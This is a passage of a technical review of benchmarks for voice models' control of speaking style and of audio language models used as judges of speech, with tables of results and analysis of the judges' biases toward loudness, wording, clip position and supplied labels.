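| Doubao | 70.8 (baseline) | 71.9 | 54.1 | 58.2 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 22.5 | 46.1 |
| Gemini Audio | 28.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 23.0 | 65.0 (baseline) | 66.5 | 61.1 | 52.4 |
| GPT Audio | 39.1 | 35.6 | 63.3 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 46.4 | 52.9 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 22.6 | 14.2 | 35.0 | 44.6 | 13.7 | 12.5 | 7.9 | 20.2 |
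| Qwen3-Omni-Realtime | 14.3 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 15.5 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 48.6 |

The Chinese and English figures cannot be compared, because the baseline is Doubao in Chinese and Gemini Audio in English. GPT Audio's overall scores of 39.1 in Chinese and 49.4 in English may mean that it controls its voice better in English, but they may equally mean that Doubao is a stronger baseline in Chinese than Gemini Audio is in English. Using the same baseline for both languages would help distinguish these explanations only if it were equally good in both.

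The baseline's own score comes from a different calculation. It is the average of its results against the other models, weighted by how well each of them did. In the Chinese variation task, the other four took 63.33%, 29.17%, 35.00% and 5.83% of the points from Doubao, so Doubao kept 36.67%, 70.83%, 65.00% and 94.17%. Its score is

(36.67 × 63.33 + 70.83 × 29.17 + 65.00 × 35.00 + 94.17 × 5.83) / (63.33 + 29.17 + 35.00 + 5.83) = 54.09

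The weights reduce the effect of easy wins but do not remove it. In the English variation task, GPT Audio narrowly beat Gemini Audio in their direct comparison, taking 52.9% of the points. Gemini Audio still has the highest score in that column, 61.1, because its score includes its wins over Doubao and the two Qwen models.

### Was changing the voice within a sentence hardest?

*SpeechParaling-Bench* reports that variation, or change within an utterance, was the hardest task, based on the judge's raw ratings, which average 56.5 out of 100 for variation, 66.0 for control and 68.6 for adaptation. The comparisons in the table cannot show this, because models share the points between them even when all of them do badly. GPT Audio's best Chinese result, for example, is on variation. The raw ratings are absolute scores, which the benchmark uses pairwise comparison to avoid, and the judge applied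 different criteria to adaptation. The gap between control and variation is easier to trust because the criteria are the same for both.

Results were similar on *VStyle* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark that tested seven models with free descriptions of an emotion, free descriptions of a style, and changes within one utterance. In Chinese, all seven scored lowest on changes within an utterance. In English, five did, while GPT-4o and Kimi-Audio scored slightly lower on emotion. However, a Gemini model was the judge in both benchmarks, so part of the pattern could reflect the judge's difficulty detecting changes.

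### What a rank correlation of 0.90 means

To validate the judge, the *SpeechParaling-Bench* team had people choose the better reply in 416 pairs, 5% of the total. The ranking of models from people's choices and the ranking from the judge's choices had a correlation of 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English. For n systems, with d the difference between a system's two ranks, Spearman's rank correlation is

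1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

With five systems, swapping two adjacent systems gives two rank differences of 1, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. The people and the judge therefore agreed on the full order in English and differed by one adjacent pair in Chinese. Five of the 120 possible orders reach at least 0.90, so a random ranking would do as well about 4% of the time.

The rank correlation is reasonable evidence about the order of systems that differ as widely as these, but weak evidence about single replies. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 70% of pairs and errs at random on the rest. A model that people prefer to the baseline 60% of the time would win 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the judge's votes, and one that people prefer 20% of the time would win 38%. The judge would rank the two models correctly even though 30% of its verdicts were wrong. A developer who wants to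 know whether a model can sigh on request needs the agreement on individual pairs, which the rank correlation doesn't measure.

A Gemini model also judges Gemini Audio here, which could bias the results in its favour. Any such bias was too small to lift Gemini Audio above third place in Chinese, and in English human raters ranked the models in the same order as the judge. A small bias could still affect close results, such as GPT Audio's narrow win over Gemini Audio on English variation. Using a judge from another company would be a simple check.

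### VStyle

VStyle's 1,523 spoken instructions, in Chinese and English, cover acoustic attributes such as speed and age, free descriptions of a style, role play, and empathy, where the user expresses a feeling and leaves the style to the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores each reply in stages:

- Wrong content scores 1, whatever the voice sounds like.
- Right content without the requested style scores 2.
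- A partly correct style scores 3.
- The full style scores 4 if the speech sounds unnatural and 5 if it sounds natural.

A system that says the right words but ignores every style request would therefore score about 2, or somewhat more where its usual voice fits the request. The open models mostly score between 2 and 3 overall, which is close to this floor.

| Model | Language | Overall | Speed | Pitch | Free description of style | Change within an utterance |
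|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 4.05 | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.23 | 4.07 |
| GPT-4o | Chinese | 3.84 | 3.10 | 3.35 | 3.51 | 3.11 |
| Doubao | English | 3.63 | 3.55 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 2.90 |
| Doubao | Chinese | 4.10 | 4.35 | 4.35 | 3.96 | 2.88 |
| Kimi-Audio | English | 2.54 | 2.45 | 1.55 | 2.41 | 2.33 |
| Kimi-Audio | Chinese | 3.11 | 3.45 | 2.95 | 2.74 | 2.43 |

Kimi-Audio's 1.55 for pitch in English is below the floor. Only a reply with the wrong content scores 1, so at least 45% of its replies must have failed on content, and the score is a poor measure of its control of pitch. Another problem is that the overall scores include empathy. In Chinese, Qwen2.5-Omni scores 2.97 overall, helped by 4.28 to 4.91 on the four kinds of empathy items, but only 2.45 for speed and 2.35 for pitch.

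To check the judge, five people rated about half of the items. One person's ratings correlated with another's at 0.79 in English and 0.71 in Chinese. The judge's correlations with one person were somewhat lower, at 0.71 and 0.65. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the judge comes close to human consistency. Its correlations with the average of the five people were 0.77 and 0.73, but an average is easier to match than one person's ratings.

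### StyleBench: more, and then more again

Users often adjust a voice by degrees, asking for "a bit faster" and then "faster still". Zhao and colleagues test this with three-turn dialogues. The model first answers normally, and the next two turns ask for a stronger or weaker version of one property. The table shows how often a model made the intended change in the second turn and in the third. The emotion figures are averages over six emotions and come from listeners, while software measured the other properties.

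| Model | Emotion | Speed | Volume | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 62.4%, then 24.3% | 81.9%, then 78.8% | 53.1%, then 50.0% | 61.9%, then 44.4% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 44.9%, then 39.4% | 77.5%, then 71.9% | 61.3%, then 49.4% | 68.1%, then 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27.5%, then 18.6% | 52.5%, then 50.6% | 46.3%, then 50.6% | 52.5%, then 50.6% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 9.5%, then 7.4% | 48.8%, then 46.3% | 48.8%, then 58.1% | 46.3%, then 45.0% |
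| LLaMA-Omni 2 | 0%, then 0% | 50.0%, then 49.4% | 50.0%, then 41.3% | 55.0%, then 46.9% |

Many values in the last three columns are near 50%, which suggests that the software counts almost any change in the right direction as a success. A model that varied its voice at random would then succeed half the time. Each of these figures is based on about 160 dialogues, so chance alone would produce scores of roughly 42% to 58%. All of the last three models' results are inside that range or within about a point of it, as are Kimi-Audio's results on volume. Only Kimi-Audio's control of speed, and of pitch in the second turn, is clearly better than chance.

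Zhao and colleagues also report the average size of the changes, counting only successful ones. When GLM-4-Voice changed its volume as requested in the second turn, the amplitude moved by 32%, which is 2.4 dB if it rose. Kimi-Audio's pitch moved by 10%, or 1.7 semitones if it rose. Listeners would hear these as small changes, since a change of about 1 dB is barely noticeable.

The emotion results show a problem specific to changing emotion by degrees. Kimi-Audio made the best first adjustment for every emotion, but its score then dropped. On anger, for example, it fell from 68.8% to 15.6% at the second adjustment. Zhao and colleagues explain that the model puts so much emotion into its first change that it has little room to add more. GLM-4-Voice began more modestly and did better at the third turn.

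The team attributes the gaps between models to training data and speech tokens, since Kimi-Audio's makers trained it on a dataset for style control. This explanation is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways. Half of the ten models did not reach the style test because their answers no longer fitted the conversation. All ten are open models.

### How fast a requested style fades

Lin and colleagues asked models to keep one style for a whole conversation and then talked to them for four turns. They combined ten styles (four emotions, two accents, loud, quiet, fast and slow) with 100 topics, which makes 1,000 conversations per model. The other speaker was a cascade built on GPT-5 mini, so the conversations developed in response to what the model said. The team defines degradation as the average shortfall in turns 2 to 4 compared with turn 1:

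degradation = average over turns 2 to 4 of max(first-turn rate − rate in that turn, 0)

GPT-4o mini sounded sad in 85% of conversations at the first turn, then in 32%, 18% and 9% at the next three. Those three rates average 65.3 points below the first.

| System | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Degradation | Degradation with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 32% | 18% | 9% | 65.3 | 30.3 |
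| GPT-4o | 78% | 65% | 44% | 45% | 26.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemini Live (2.5 Flash) | 72% | 54% | 47% | 51% | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 17% | 4% | 4% | 1% | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 17% | 4% | 4% | 0% | 14.3 | – |
| Cascade, instructed at every turn | 62% | 58% | 60% | 64% | 2.0 | – |

Low degradation is a good result only if the first-turn score was high. Step-Audio 2 mini and Qwen2.5-Omni lose few points because they scored low in the first turn. Happiness scores also need careful interpretation, because models often sound cheerful by default. Step-Audio 2 mini sounded happy in 94% of its replies when the instruction concerned only speed or volume, so its 100% for happiness in the first turn is hardly evidence of control.

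Some styles last better than others. Gemini Live kept an Indian English accent through all four turns, while GPT-4o mini's score for that accent fell by almost 50 points. When the user asked for a different accent partway through a conversation, both GPT-4o and Gemini Live switched and stayed above 90%. After a switch from anger to sadness, GPT-4o fell from 82% to 40% within two more turns. Combining styles is harder still. When the user asked for an Indian accent and, one turn later, for slow speech as well, GPT-4o met both requests in 88% of conversations at first and 59% two turns later. Gemini Live stayed at 97% or above.

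### What restores it

The commercial models could still recall the instruction. When the user asked them before each turn to restate the style, GPT-4o and Gemini Live named it correctly at least 97% of the time, and GPT-4o mini at least 93%. Step-Audio 2 mini did so only 55% to 89% of the time. Restating the style also helped the models follow it, though Step-Audio 2 mini hardly improved. GPT-4o mini's degradation fell from 49.7 to 14.9 on the Indian accent and from 20.9 to 1.5 on slow speech, but it still lost 30 points on sadness.

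To find out why models drop an instructed style, Lin and colleagues examined Step-Audio 2 mini's attention. The share of attention on the style instruction fell from about 8.5% in the first turn to 0.6% in the fourth. This is suggestive, but the share on any short passage falls as a conversation grows. Step-Audio 2 mini also failed to recall the instruction more often than the other models, so the result may not explain the commercial models, which could recall the style but still dropped it.

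The cascade barely degraded because its text-to-speech system received the style instruction at every turn. Developers can do the same by repeating the instruction before each reply. Instructions worked less well in the system message than in the user's turn. Moving the request for a sad voice to the system message lowered the first-turn rate by about 30 points for GPT-4o and 50 for GPT-4o mini, and requests there for a faster or slower voice had almost no effect. These were 2025 models, so the result does not show how well GPT-Live-1 follows a tone set in its system prompt.

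### How the automatic measures compare with listeners

Lin and colleagues calculated speed and volume, and used classifiers for accent and emotion. To check the classifiers, three people judged each of 720 clips. The accent classifier agreed with their majority at a kappa of 0.81, which makes the accent results solid. On emotion, Emotion2vec reached only 0.48 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.46. The team points out that people agree about as often in common emotion datasets, but those datasets ask people to choose among several emotions, whereas here they only had to say whether a clip matched the requested one.

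An emotion classifier with that much error can still detect a fall from 85% to 9%, unless its errors change from turn to turn. It is less useful for low scores. It detected anger in only 13% to 17% of replies even from the cascade, which received a fresh instruction every time. The voice may rarely sound angry, or the classifier may miss the anger. Speed and volume are calculated accurately, but a reply passes if it is faster by any margin, so a listener might not notice the difference.

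The team also distinguished speaking faster from saying less. When asked to speak fast, Gemini Live used fewer words, while GPT-4o used about the same number but said them in less time. Over four turns, the difference in pace between "fast" and "slow" conversations shrank for every model they examined.

### Voice models released in 2026

Most of these scores describe models from 2025. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested GPT-Live, GPT-Realtime, Gemini Live, three open models and a cascade. Each system received ten requests to whisper, and only Gemini Live complied with most of them (8 of 10). With so few requests, its true rate could lie anywhere from 44% to 97%, but the test does show that several current systems often fail to whisper when asked, which anyone could check by ear.

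In *Interactive TTS*, Tian, Xia and colleagues (2026), who work at Alibaba, tested the company's newer Qwen models on VStyle and SpeechParaling-Bench. The VStyle scores run from 1 to 5, and the other columns give win rates against the two baselines, combined over both languages.

| System | VStyle, overall | Control | Variation | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive TTS | 3.82 | 44.0% | 34.5% | 80.3% |
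| Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime | 3.64 | 31.2% | 36.6% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 3.53 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 2.85 | 7.2% | 6.7% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.42 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 47.4% |

On control and variation, Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime is far ahead of the related Omni models but still loses about two thirds of its comparisons with baselines from 2025. The scores in the VStyle column cannot be compared with the original scores. Tian and colleagues average over all items, while Zhan and colleagues gave the four categories equal weight, but that explains only part of the difference. On empathy alone, GPT-4o averaged about 4.8 in the original test and 3.68 in the new one, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge both times. The two runs may differ in model versions or settings. Whatever the cause, such scores are safe to compare only within one run.

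Interactive TTS works like a cascade with an extra step. At each turn, one model reads and listens to the conversation and writes a style instruction, such as a request for a slightly faster, reassuring tone, and a text-to-speech system speaks the reply in that style. Its lead on VStyle is partly circular, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also chose the best readings for its training. The system also spoke replies written by Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime, so the comparison between the two is mainly of their voices.

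Another 2026 benchmark, *SteerDuplex* (Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues), contains 390 spoken requests about tone, persona, accent, and speed or length. An audio judge compares each reply with a reference recording rather than a general idea of the style. Moshi and PersonaPlex, two open models that listen and speak at the same time, met all the voice criteria on 20.6% and 16.4% of requests. A version of Moshi that the team trained on such requests reached 65.1%, so the low scores are due more to training than to a limit of the design. The trained model met all the voice and content criteria on only 32% to 51% of requests.

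*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) reports a test of instruction following and style control in 30 longer conversations, with about 315 turns in total. The model scored 4.38 for spoken replies, compared with 4.07 for version 3.0 and 4.26 for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2. Its score for switching between compound emotions rose from 2.93 to 4.00. These scores come from the maker's own test, and a lead of 0.12 across 30 conversations is too small to rank the two companies' models.

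Hume reports that current voice models can sound like a different person when they change style strongly. Tian and colleagues asked 17 people to rate how well text-to-speech systems kept the same speaker across 21 styles. Their starting system, Qwen3-TTS, scored 4.12. Training that selected readings for both style and speaker raised this to 4.51 and increased the share of style instructions the system followed from 79.5% to 89.6%. Higgs Audio TTS followed 81.4% of instructions, slightly more than Qwen3-TTS before this training, but scored only 3.86 for keeping the same speaker.

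## Audio models as judges of speech

Many of the scores for spoken replies and voice control come from audio models acting as judges, because human listeners are slow and expensive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SpeechJudge*, had 69 people compare 99,000 pairs of clips over two months. They put the market value of this work at about $70,000, or 70 cents a pair. Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Between the Lines*, used the audio version of GPT-4o to judge 497 pairs for $12.53, or about 2.5 cents a pair. This saving is useful only if the model grades the property being tested.

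### Three kinds of judge

A general audio model can judge speech if a prompt tells it what to listen for. It either scores one clip on a scale or picks the better of two. *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o's audio version on narrow questions about pairs of clips. The model correctly identified the faster clip 46.9% of the time and correctly judged whether two pronunciations of a word matched 46.0% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. People scored 77.8% and 69.5%, respectively.

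Joining the two clips into one recording and adding four solved examples raised GPT-4o's average over six tasks from 60.2% to 66.9%, compared with 76.2% for people. Its score on pace was still only 55.3%.

Zhang and colleagues trained a speech judge on human preferences. Raters heard two synthetic readings of the same text and said which sounded more natural. They agreed unanimously on 51.5% of the pairs, and agreement was lower for expressive voices. The team trained the judge, Qwen2.5-Omni, first on explanations written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, then by reinforcement learning on pairs that Gemini had misjudged.

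On 1,000 test pairs, this judge picked the clip that people preferred 77.2% of the time, or 79.4% with ten attempts per pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best judge without special training, scored 69.1%. The test includes only pairs on which all raters agreed and none called a tie, so scores would probably be lower on ordinary pairs. The training also does not cover whether a natural voice suits the situation.

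According to *GSRM* (2026), which also builds a judge of naturalness, general speech models struggle mainly with extracting fine vocal cues from audio, and less with reasoning about them. In TRACE, a system by Chandra and colleagues, a text model judges speech without having to extract these cues itself. Software gives it a transcript of each reply, emotion scores from emotion2vec, estimates of accent and sound quality, and measurements of pitch, loudness and pace. The text model judges content, voice quality and delivery separately, and a fixed rule combines the three judgments. ParaS2S's judge has a similar design.

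TRACE's possible verdicts are that one reply is better, that both are good or that both are bad. The table shows how often three judges built on Gemini 2.5 Flash matched a human rater's choice among these verdicts. SpeakBench, by Manakul and colleagues, includes tasks such as reciting the alphabet in the voice of a film trailer. The S2S-Arena pairs are the English part of its human-judged set. The "both bad" row is derived from the rater's label counts.

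| Judge | SpeakBench: delivery | SpeakBench: overall | S2S-Arena: delivery | S2S-Arena: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, from the audio | 21.4% | 61.1% | 37.7% | 47.5% |
| Gemini, from the transcripts | 29.8% | 62.7% | 35.4% | 45.9% |
| TRACE | 39.6% | 68.6% | 48.1% | 57.0% |
| Always answering "both bad" | 77.1% | 17.1% | 55.1% | 57.6% |
| A second human rating | 82.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

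TRACE did better on delivery than the other two judges, at a third of the audio judge's cost, but all three were weak at judging it. The human rater found the delivery of both replies bad in 383 of the 497 SpeakBench pairs. A judge that always gave that answer would match the rater nearly twice as often as TRACE did, and on S2S-Arena it would equal TRACE's overall score.

### The case for trusting audio judges

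*Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* reports the most favourable result for audio judges. Four voice models each spoke 20 sentences in a requested style, such as stressing one word or sobbing. Four people and two audio models rated the 80 recordings from 1 to 5. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings correlated with a person's at 0.640, while two people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.596. People and Gemini both rated GPT-4o the best speaker.

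This does not mean that Gemini judges better than people do. Its rating combined five attempts, which evens out random errors, while each person rated a clip once. A fairer rival is a small panel. If two people's ratings correlate at r and their errors are independent, the average of k people correlates with another person's rating at

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.596, the average rating of two people reaches a correlation of 0.67 and that of three people reaches 0.70, both above Gemini. Even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.77 because the ratings are noisy. Gemini's lead of 0.044 over a single person is small for a test of 80 recordings of only 20 sentences. GPT-4o, the other audio judge, correlated with people at just 0.355, so the result supports Gemini 2.5 Pro on this task, not audio judges in general.

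In the same study, the models also acted out scenes with two characters. Two people's style ratings of these scenes correlated at only 0.253, so the higher correlation between Gemini's ratings and a person's, 0.319, is weak evidence that Gemini judges style well.

Judges appear much more accurate when they rank whole systems than when they compare single pairs. Manakul and colleagues had three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash vote on each SpeakBench pair, one judging the words, one the delivery and one the sound quality. The resulting ranking of 13 voice systems had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from human choices. As in SpeechParaling-Bench's validation, a judge can get many single pairs wrong and still rank the systems correctly, because the errors can average out.

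The judge may also reach the right ranking from the words alone. Chandra and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices with the original human choices in both datasets. On SpeakBench, the model agreed with people more often when it judged transcripts (59.8%) than when it judged audio (51.4%). On S2S-Arena, it agreed about equally often (78.8% and 78.6%). The 78.8% from transcripts is close to the 82.9% agreement that Jiang and colleagues relied on when they let Gemini 2.5 Pro judge their main study, though the two figures come from different Gemini models and slightly different sets of pairs.

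A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which human answers it is compared with. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for generated conversations between several speakers, compares its judge with people on six qualities. Agreement was 65% to 73% with individual raters and 66% to 82% with the most common human answer, partly because the second comparison drops cases where no two raters agreed. The benchmark also gives half a point when either the judge or the human, but not both, declares a tie. A judge that always answered "tie" would therefore score at least 50%, and 67% if people used the three answers equally often.

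### When neither clip is better

*ParaPairAudioBench* tests judges on one property of the voice at a time. Each of its 5,175 pairs of clips comes with an instruction, such as to sound like a child or to stress a certain word, and the judge must pick the clip that fits it better or declare a tie. A tie is correct when both clips fit or neither does. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The human figures come from six raters and 50 pairs per property.

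| Listener or judge | Average, five properties | Style: one clip fits better | Style: tie | Emphasis: one clip fits better | Emphasis: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.2 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 95.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.5 | 79.0 | 18.0 | 82.3 | 19.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | 50.2 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 79.3 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 46.4 | 69.0 | 3.8 | 74.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 44.0 | 54.0 | 17.6 | 65.1 | 10.2 |
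| SpeechJudge | 33.8 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 63.0 | 4.7 |

Gemini's scores are fairly close to people's when one clip fits better. On speaking rate, which has no ties, Gemini scores 88.9% and people score 91.0%. When neither clip fits better, Gemini usually picks a winner anyway, so it would often rank one voice model above another when both fail to whisper.

On average, SpeechJudge does no better than guessing. It learned to recognise naturalness, but that skill did not carry over to judging whether a voice sounds old or stresses the right word.

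On style, Gemini scored 83.8% when the two clips had the same words and 36.6% when the words differed. The benchmark paper concludes that models lean on the text when they judge style, but its figures suggest that most of the gap arises because the pairs with different words contain most of the ties. Gemini's overall style score of 48.5% implies that about a quarter of the 1,440 style pairs, or 360, have the same words. SpeechJudge got 65.6% of those right, about 236 pairs, but recognised only about 12 of the 720 ties. At least 224 of the 360 were therefore not ties.

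The human scores support this. People scored 86.0% both on pairs with the same words and on pairs with a better clip, and 85.3% both on pairs with different words and on ties. In the human sample, the same-word pairs were therefore probably the ones with a better clip, and the different-word pairs were probably the ties. If every tie in the full set has different words, Gemini was right on about 74% of the different-word pairs that had a better clip. Different wording would then lower its accuracy by about 10 points, and the rest of the 47-point gap would come from its tendency not to declare ties.

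### Does the judge use the user's tone?

To grade a conversation, a judge must decide which reply suits the way the user spoke, as well as choose between two voices. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, August 2026) audits the ability to match a reply to the user's way of speaking.

They took 189 neutrally worded remarks from CAVA, an existing test suite for voice assistants, and had a text-to-speech system speak each one in two emotions that call for different replies. For example, a user might say "They moved the deadline again" once angrily and once sadly. In the pairwise format, the judge gets one of the two recordings and both replies, and picks the reply that fits. A judge that ignores the tone scores 50%. In the matching format, the judge gets both recordings and both replies and has to pair them up, and guessing also scores 50%.

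The team also built 1,000 longer items from task conversations, such as travel bookings. Each conversation has two versions with the same words, but the user starts to sound frustrated at a different turn in each, after a different failure by the assistant. The right reply deals with the failure that caused the frustration. The table shows the judge's percentage accuracy when the prompt told it to attend to the emotion or to where it changed.

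| Judge | One remark: pairwise | One remark: matching | Conversation: pairwise | Conversation: matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3 | 91.0 | 51.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1 | 86.0 | 54.5 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 83.1 | 53.0 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 55.9 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.1 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
| People, median | 63.0 | – | 90.0 | – |

On whole conversations, people scored 87.5% to 93.9%, while no model judge did much better than guessing in the pairwise format that benchmarks use. These judges therefore cannot tell whether an agent understood why a customer became angry.

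Results on the single remarks are harder to interpret because people found them difficult too. Seven students scored between 54% and 72%, and the only person who got everything right was one of the paper's authors, who judged 25 items. The team counts a reply as correct because they wrote it for that emotion. If listeners choose it only about 62% of the time, either the synthetic emotion is faint or the other reply fits nearly as well. Gemini 3 Pro scored 65.3%, about the same as an ordinary listener, so the single remarks do not show that it judges worse than people.

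Gemini 3 Pro's scores show that it fails to use what it can detect. Matching should be easier than pairwise judgment because the judge has two recordings instead of one, but the extra evidence explains only part of the gap. In the standard statistical model of such choices, an unbiased listener who is right 65.3% of the time with one recording would be right about 71% of the time in matching. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.0%. Conversely, a matching score of 91.0% predicts about 83% in pairwise judgment. The judge probably often prefers one reply regardless of the user's tone, and that preference cannot help it in matching, where it must assign each reply to a recording. The students did not do the matching task, so the audit does not show whether people have the same weakness.

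### Perception, mapping and judgment

Miller and colleagues added two probes for each item to locate the failures. In the perception probe, the judge identifies the emotion the user expressed. In the mapping probe, the judge is told the emotion in writing and picks the reply that fits. A judge that passes both has the skills it needs, and the pairwise question then tests whether it combines them.

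Gemini 3 Pro answered the pairwise question incorrectly on 26% of the single remarks for which it had passed both probes, one for perceiving the emotion and one for recognizing a fitting reply. GPT-4o more often failed to name the emotion. Two judges with similar accuracy can therefore need different fixes, such as clearer instructions for one and better perception of emotion in speech for the other.

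DeSTA2.5 failed the pairwise question on 51% of the items where it had passed both probes, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. On the conversations, even Gemini 3 Pro passed all three steps on only 31% of items. The perception probe is strict there, since the judge has to name the user's emotion at every turn.

Most of the audit uses synthetic speech. When the team replaced the users' remarks with CAVA's human recordings, the pattern of failures hardly changed for any model. They also replaced Gemini's annotations for the conversations with GPT's to check whether Gemini judges did better because Gemini had helped make the test. The ranking stayed roughly the same.

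### What makes a clip win

An audio judge may also reward sounds unrelated to the question. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) changed one property of a clip at a time and tested six judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of SpeechJudge. Five of the judges can compare clips, and fifteen people judged a sample of the same pairs. The table shows how often the changed clip won, counting each tie as half a win.

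| Changed clip | Compared with | Judges, average of five | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dB louder | The same recording | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Fuller wording | Shorter sentence with the same meaning | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| Sad delivery | Neutral, same speaker and words | 40.3% | 21.7% |
| Happy delivery | Neutral, same speaker and words | 53.1% | 40.7% |

All five model judges favoured the louder of two copies that differed only in volume. Human listeners did too, so this flaw affects listening tests in general, not only automated ones. The preference for fuller wording is mostly limited to the model judges, since the human result is within the range of chance. Clip length alone does not explain this preference, because the shorter sentence won only 41% of the time when lengthened with silence and 46% when lengthened by repetition.

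People disliked sad delivery more than the model judges did. They were asked which clip had better naturalness and speech quality, and sad voices lost whether or not sadness suited the context. An agent that answers a bereaved caller in a subdued voice would lose points on such a test even though the voice is appropriate. A benchmark of emotional replies therefore needs to score emotional fit separately from speech quality.

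The human judgments covered only 60 pairs, which is enough to confirm large differences, such as the one for fuller wording, but not small ones.

Most judges also explain their choices, but the explanations did little to reveal these preferences. When UniSRM, one of the specialised judges, chose between clips of different volume, its explanations never included the words "loud" or "volume". They were always about prosody and naturalness, so a reader would conclude that the louder clip had better prosody.

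### Labels, hints and clip order

Audio models that judge speech can rely entirely on side information instead of the audio. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, July 2026) tested six audio models in three common set-ups.

In a set-up modelled on TRACE, the judge receives a written description of a clip, including a classifier's label. Park and colleagues inserted wrong labels but also supplied the recording, so the judge could check the labels against it. The clips came from RAVDESS, with eight emotions to choose from, and from a four-language corpus.

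| Judge | Emotion: recording alone | Emotion: recording and wrong label | Language: recording alone | Language: recording and wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 38% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 35% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-Audio | 29% | 0% | 99% | 99% |

The judges mostly repeated wrong emotion labels but rejected wrong language labels. Park and colleagues conclude that a judge copies a label only when it can't work out the answer from the audio. The language test only weakly supports this, because the written description included a transcript, which shows whether the speaker used French or German. Gemini and GPT-Audio's text counterpart rejected the wrong language label even without the recording.

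The emotion result still matters for TRACE and for any judge that receives emotion2vec's output, including ParaS2S's. When the label was right, nearly all the judges scored 80%, the same as the classifier's accuracy on these clips. Much of a judge's apparent reasoning about emotion may just repeat the classifier's answer.

In another set-up, Park and colleagues gave the judge the recording and a written reference answer, which they again made wrong. How often a judge repeated the wrong answer depended on its position in the prompt. GPT-Audio repeated a wrong emotion 45% of the time when it came after the question and 99% of the time when it appeared as a hint in the scoring guide.

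In the remaining set-up, judges compared two clips, and the team ran each comparison in both orders. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni chose the same position every time, whichever clip was there, on all four kinds of comparison. GPT-Audio did so for 97% of pairs in which one clip was clean and the other full of noise. Gemini 3 Flash was much steadier and chose the clean clip 98% of the time, but on naturalness, where the difference is smaller, it chose by position for 42% of pairs. Judges fall back on position when the clips are hard to tell apart, and a benchmark's leading models are usually the hardest to tell apart.

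### Rankings and training

An error that affects all models equally changes their ranking little. Manakul and colleagues found that their judges preferred longer answers, but this barely affected the ranking because no system consistently gave longer answers than the others. In SPEARBench, however, GPT-realtime-2's answers were almost twice as long as Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's.

The size of such an effect on an Elo rating follows from the win rate p:

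rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

If the judges' average in the table above held across a leaderboard, a model 6 dB louder than an otherwise equal rival would win 57.8% of comparisons and gain about 55 points. A model with fuller wording would gain about 153 points with judges and 33 with listeners. The top three models in S2S-Arena are 14 points apart. Real voice models differ in many ways at once, so these gains won't simply add up, but they are large enough to decide first place.

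Training makes the problem worse because the model changes its behaviour to suit the judge. A consistent preference in the judge steers what the model learns, whereas random errors only slow the learning down. If the judge scores the loudest of several equally fitting replies highest, reinforcement learning teaches the model to speak more loudly. SpeechJudge proposes its judge as a reward for training text-to-speech systems, and Huo and colleagues found that this judge slightly favours the louder clip (54.1%).

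A listening test can expose part of the problem, as it did for ParaS2S, where people heard a smaller gain than the judge's scores showed. But the test would not reveal the judge's bias toward loud voices if the listeners shared it.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results keeps clip position from deciding a ranking. It doubles the number of comparisons, and it doesn't make the judge's verdicts depend on the audio. A judge that always picks the first clip gives each clip one win, so every pair becomes a draw. The share of verdicts that change with the order is therefore worth reporting with the score. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most consistent model on *ParaPairAudioBench*, has a position bias.

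Input format also matters, but no single format suits every judge. Manakul and colleagues got better results by joining the two clips into one recording, while *ParaPairAudioBench* found no real difference. In tests by Park and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right speaker 88% of the time when the clips were joined, but always picked the same position when they were separate.

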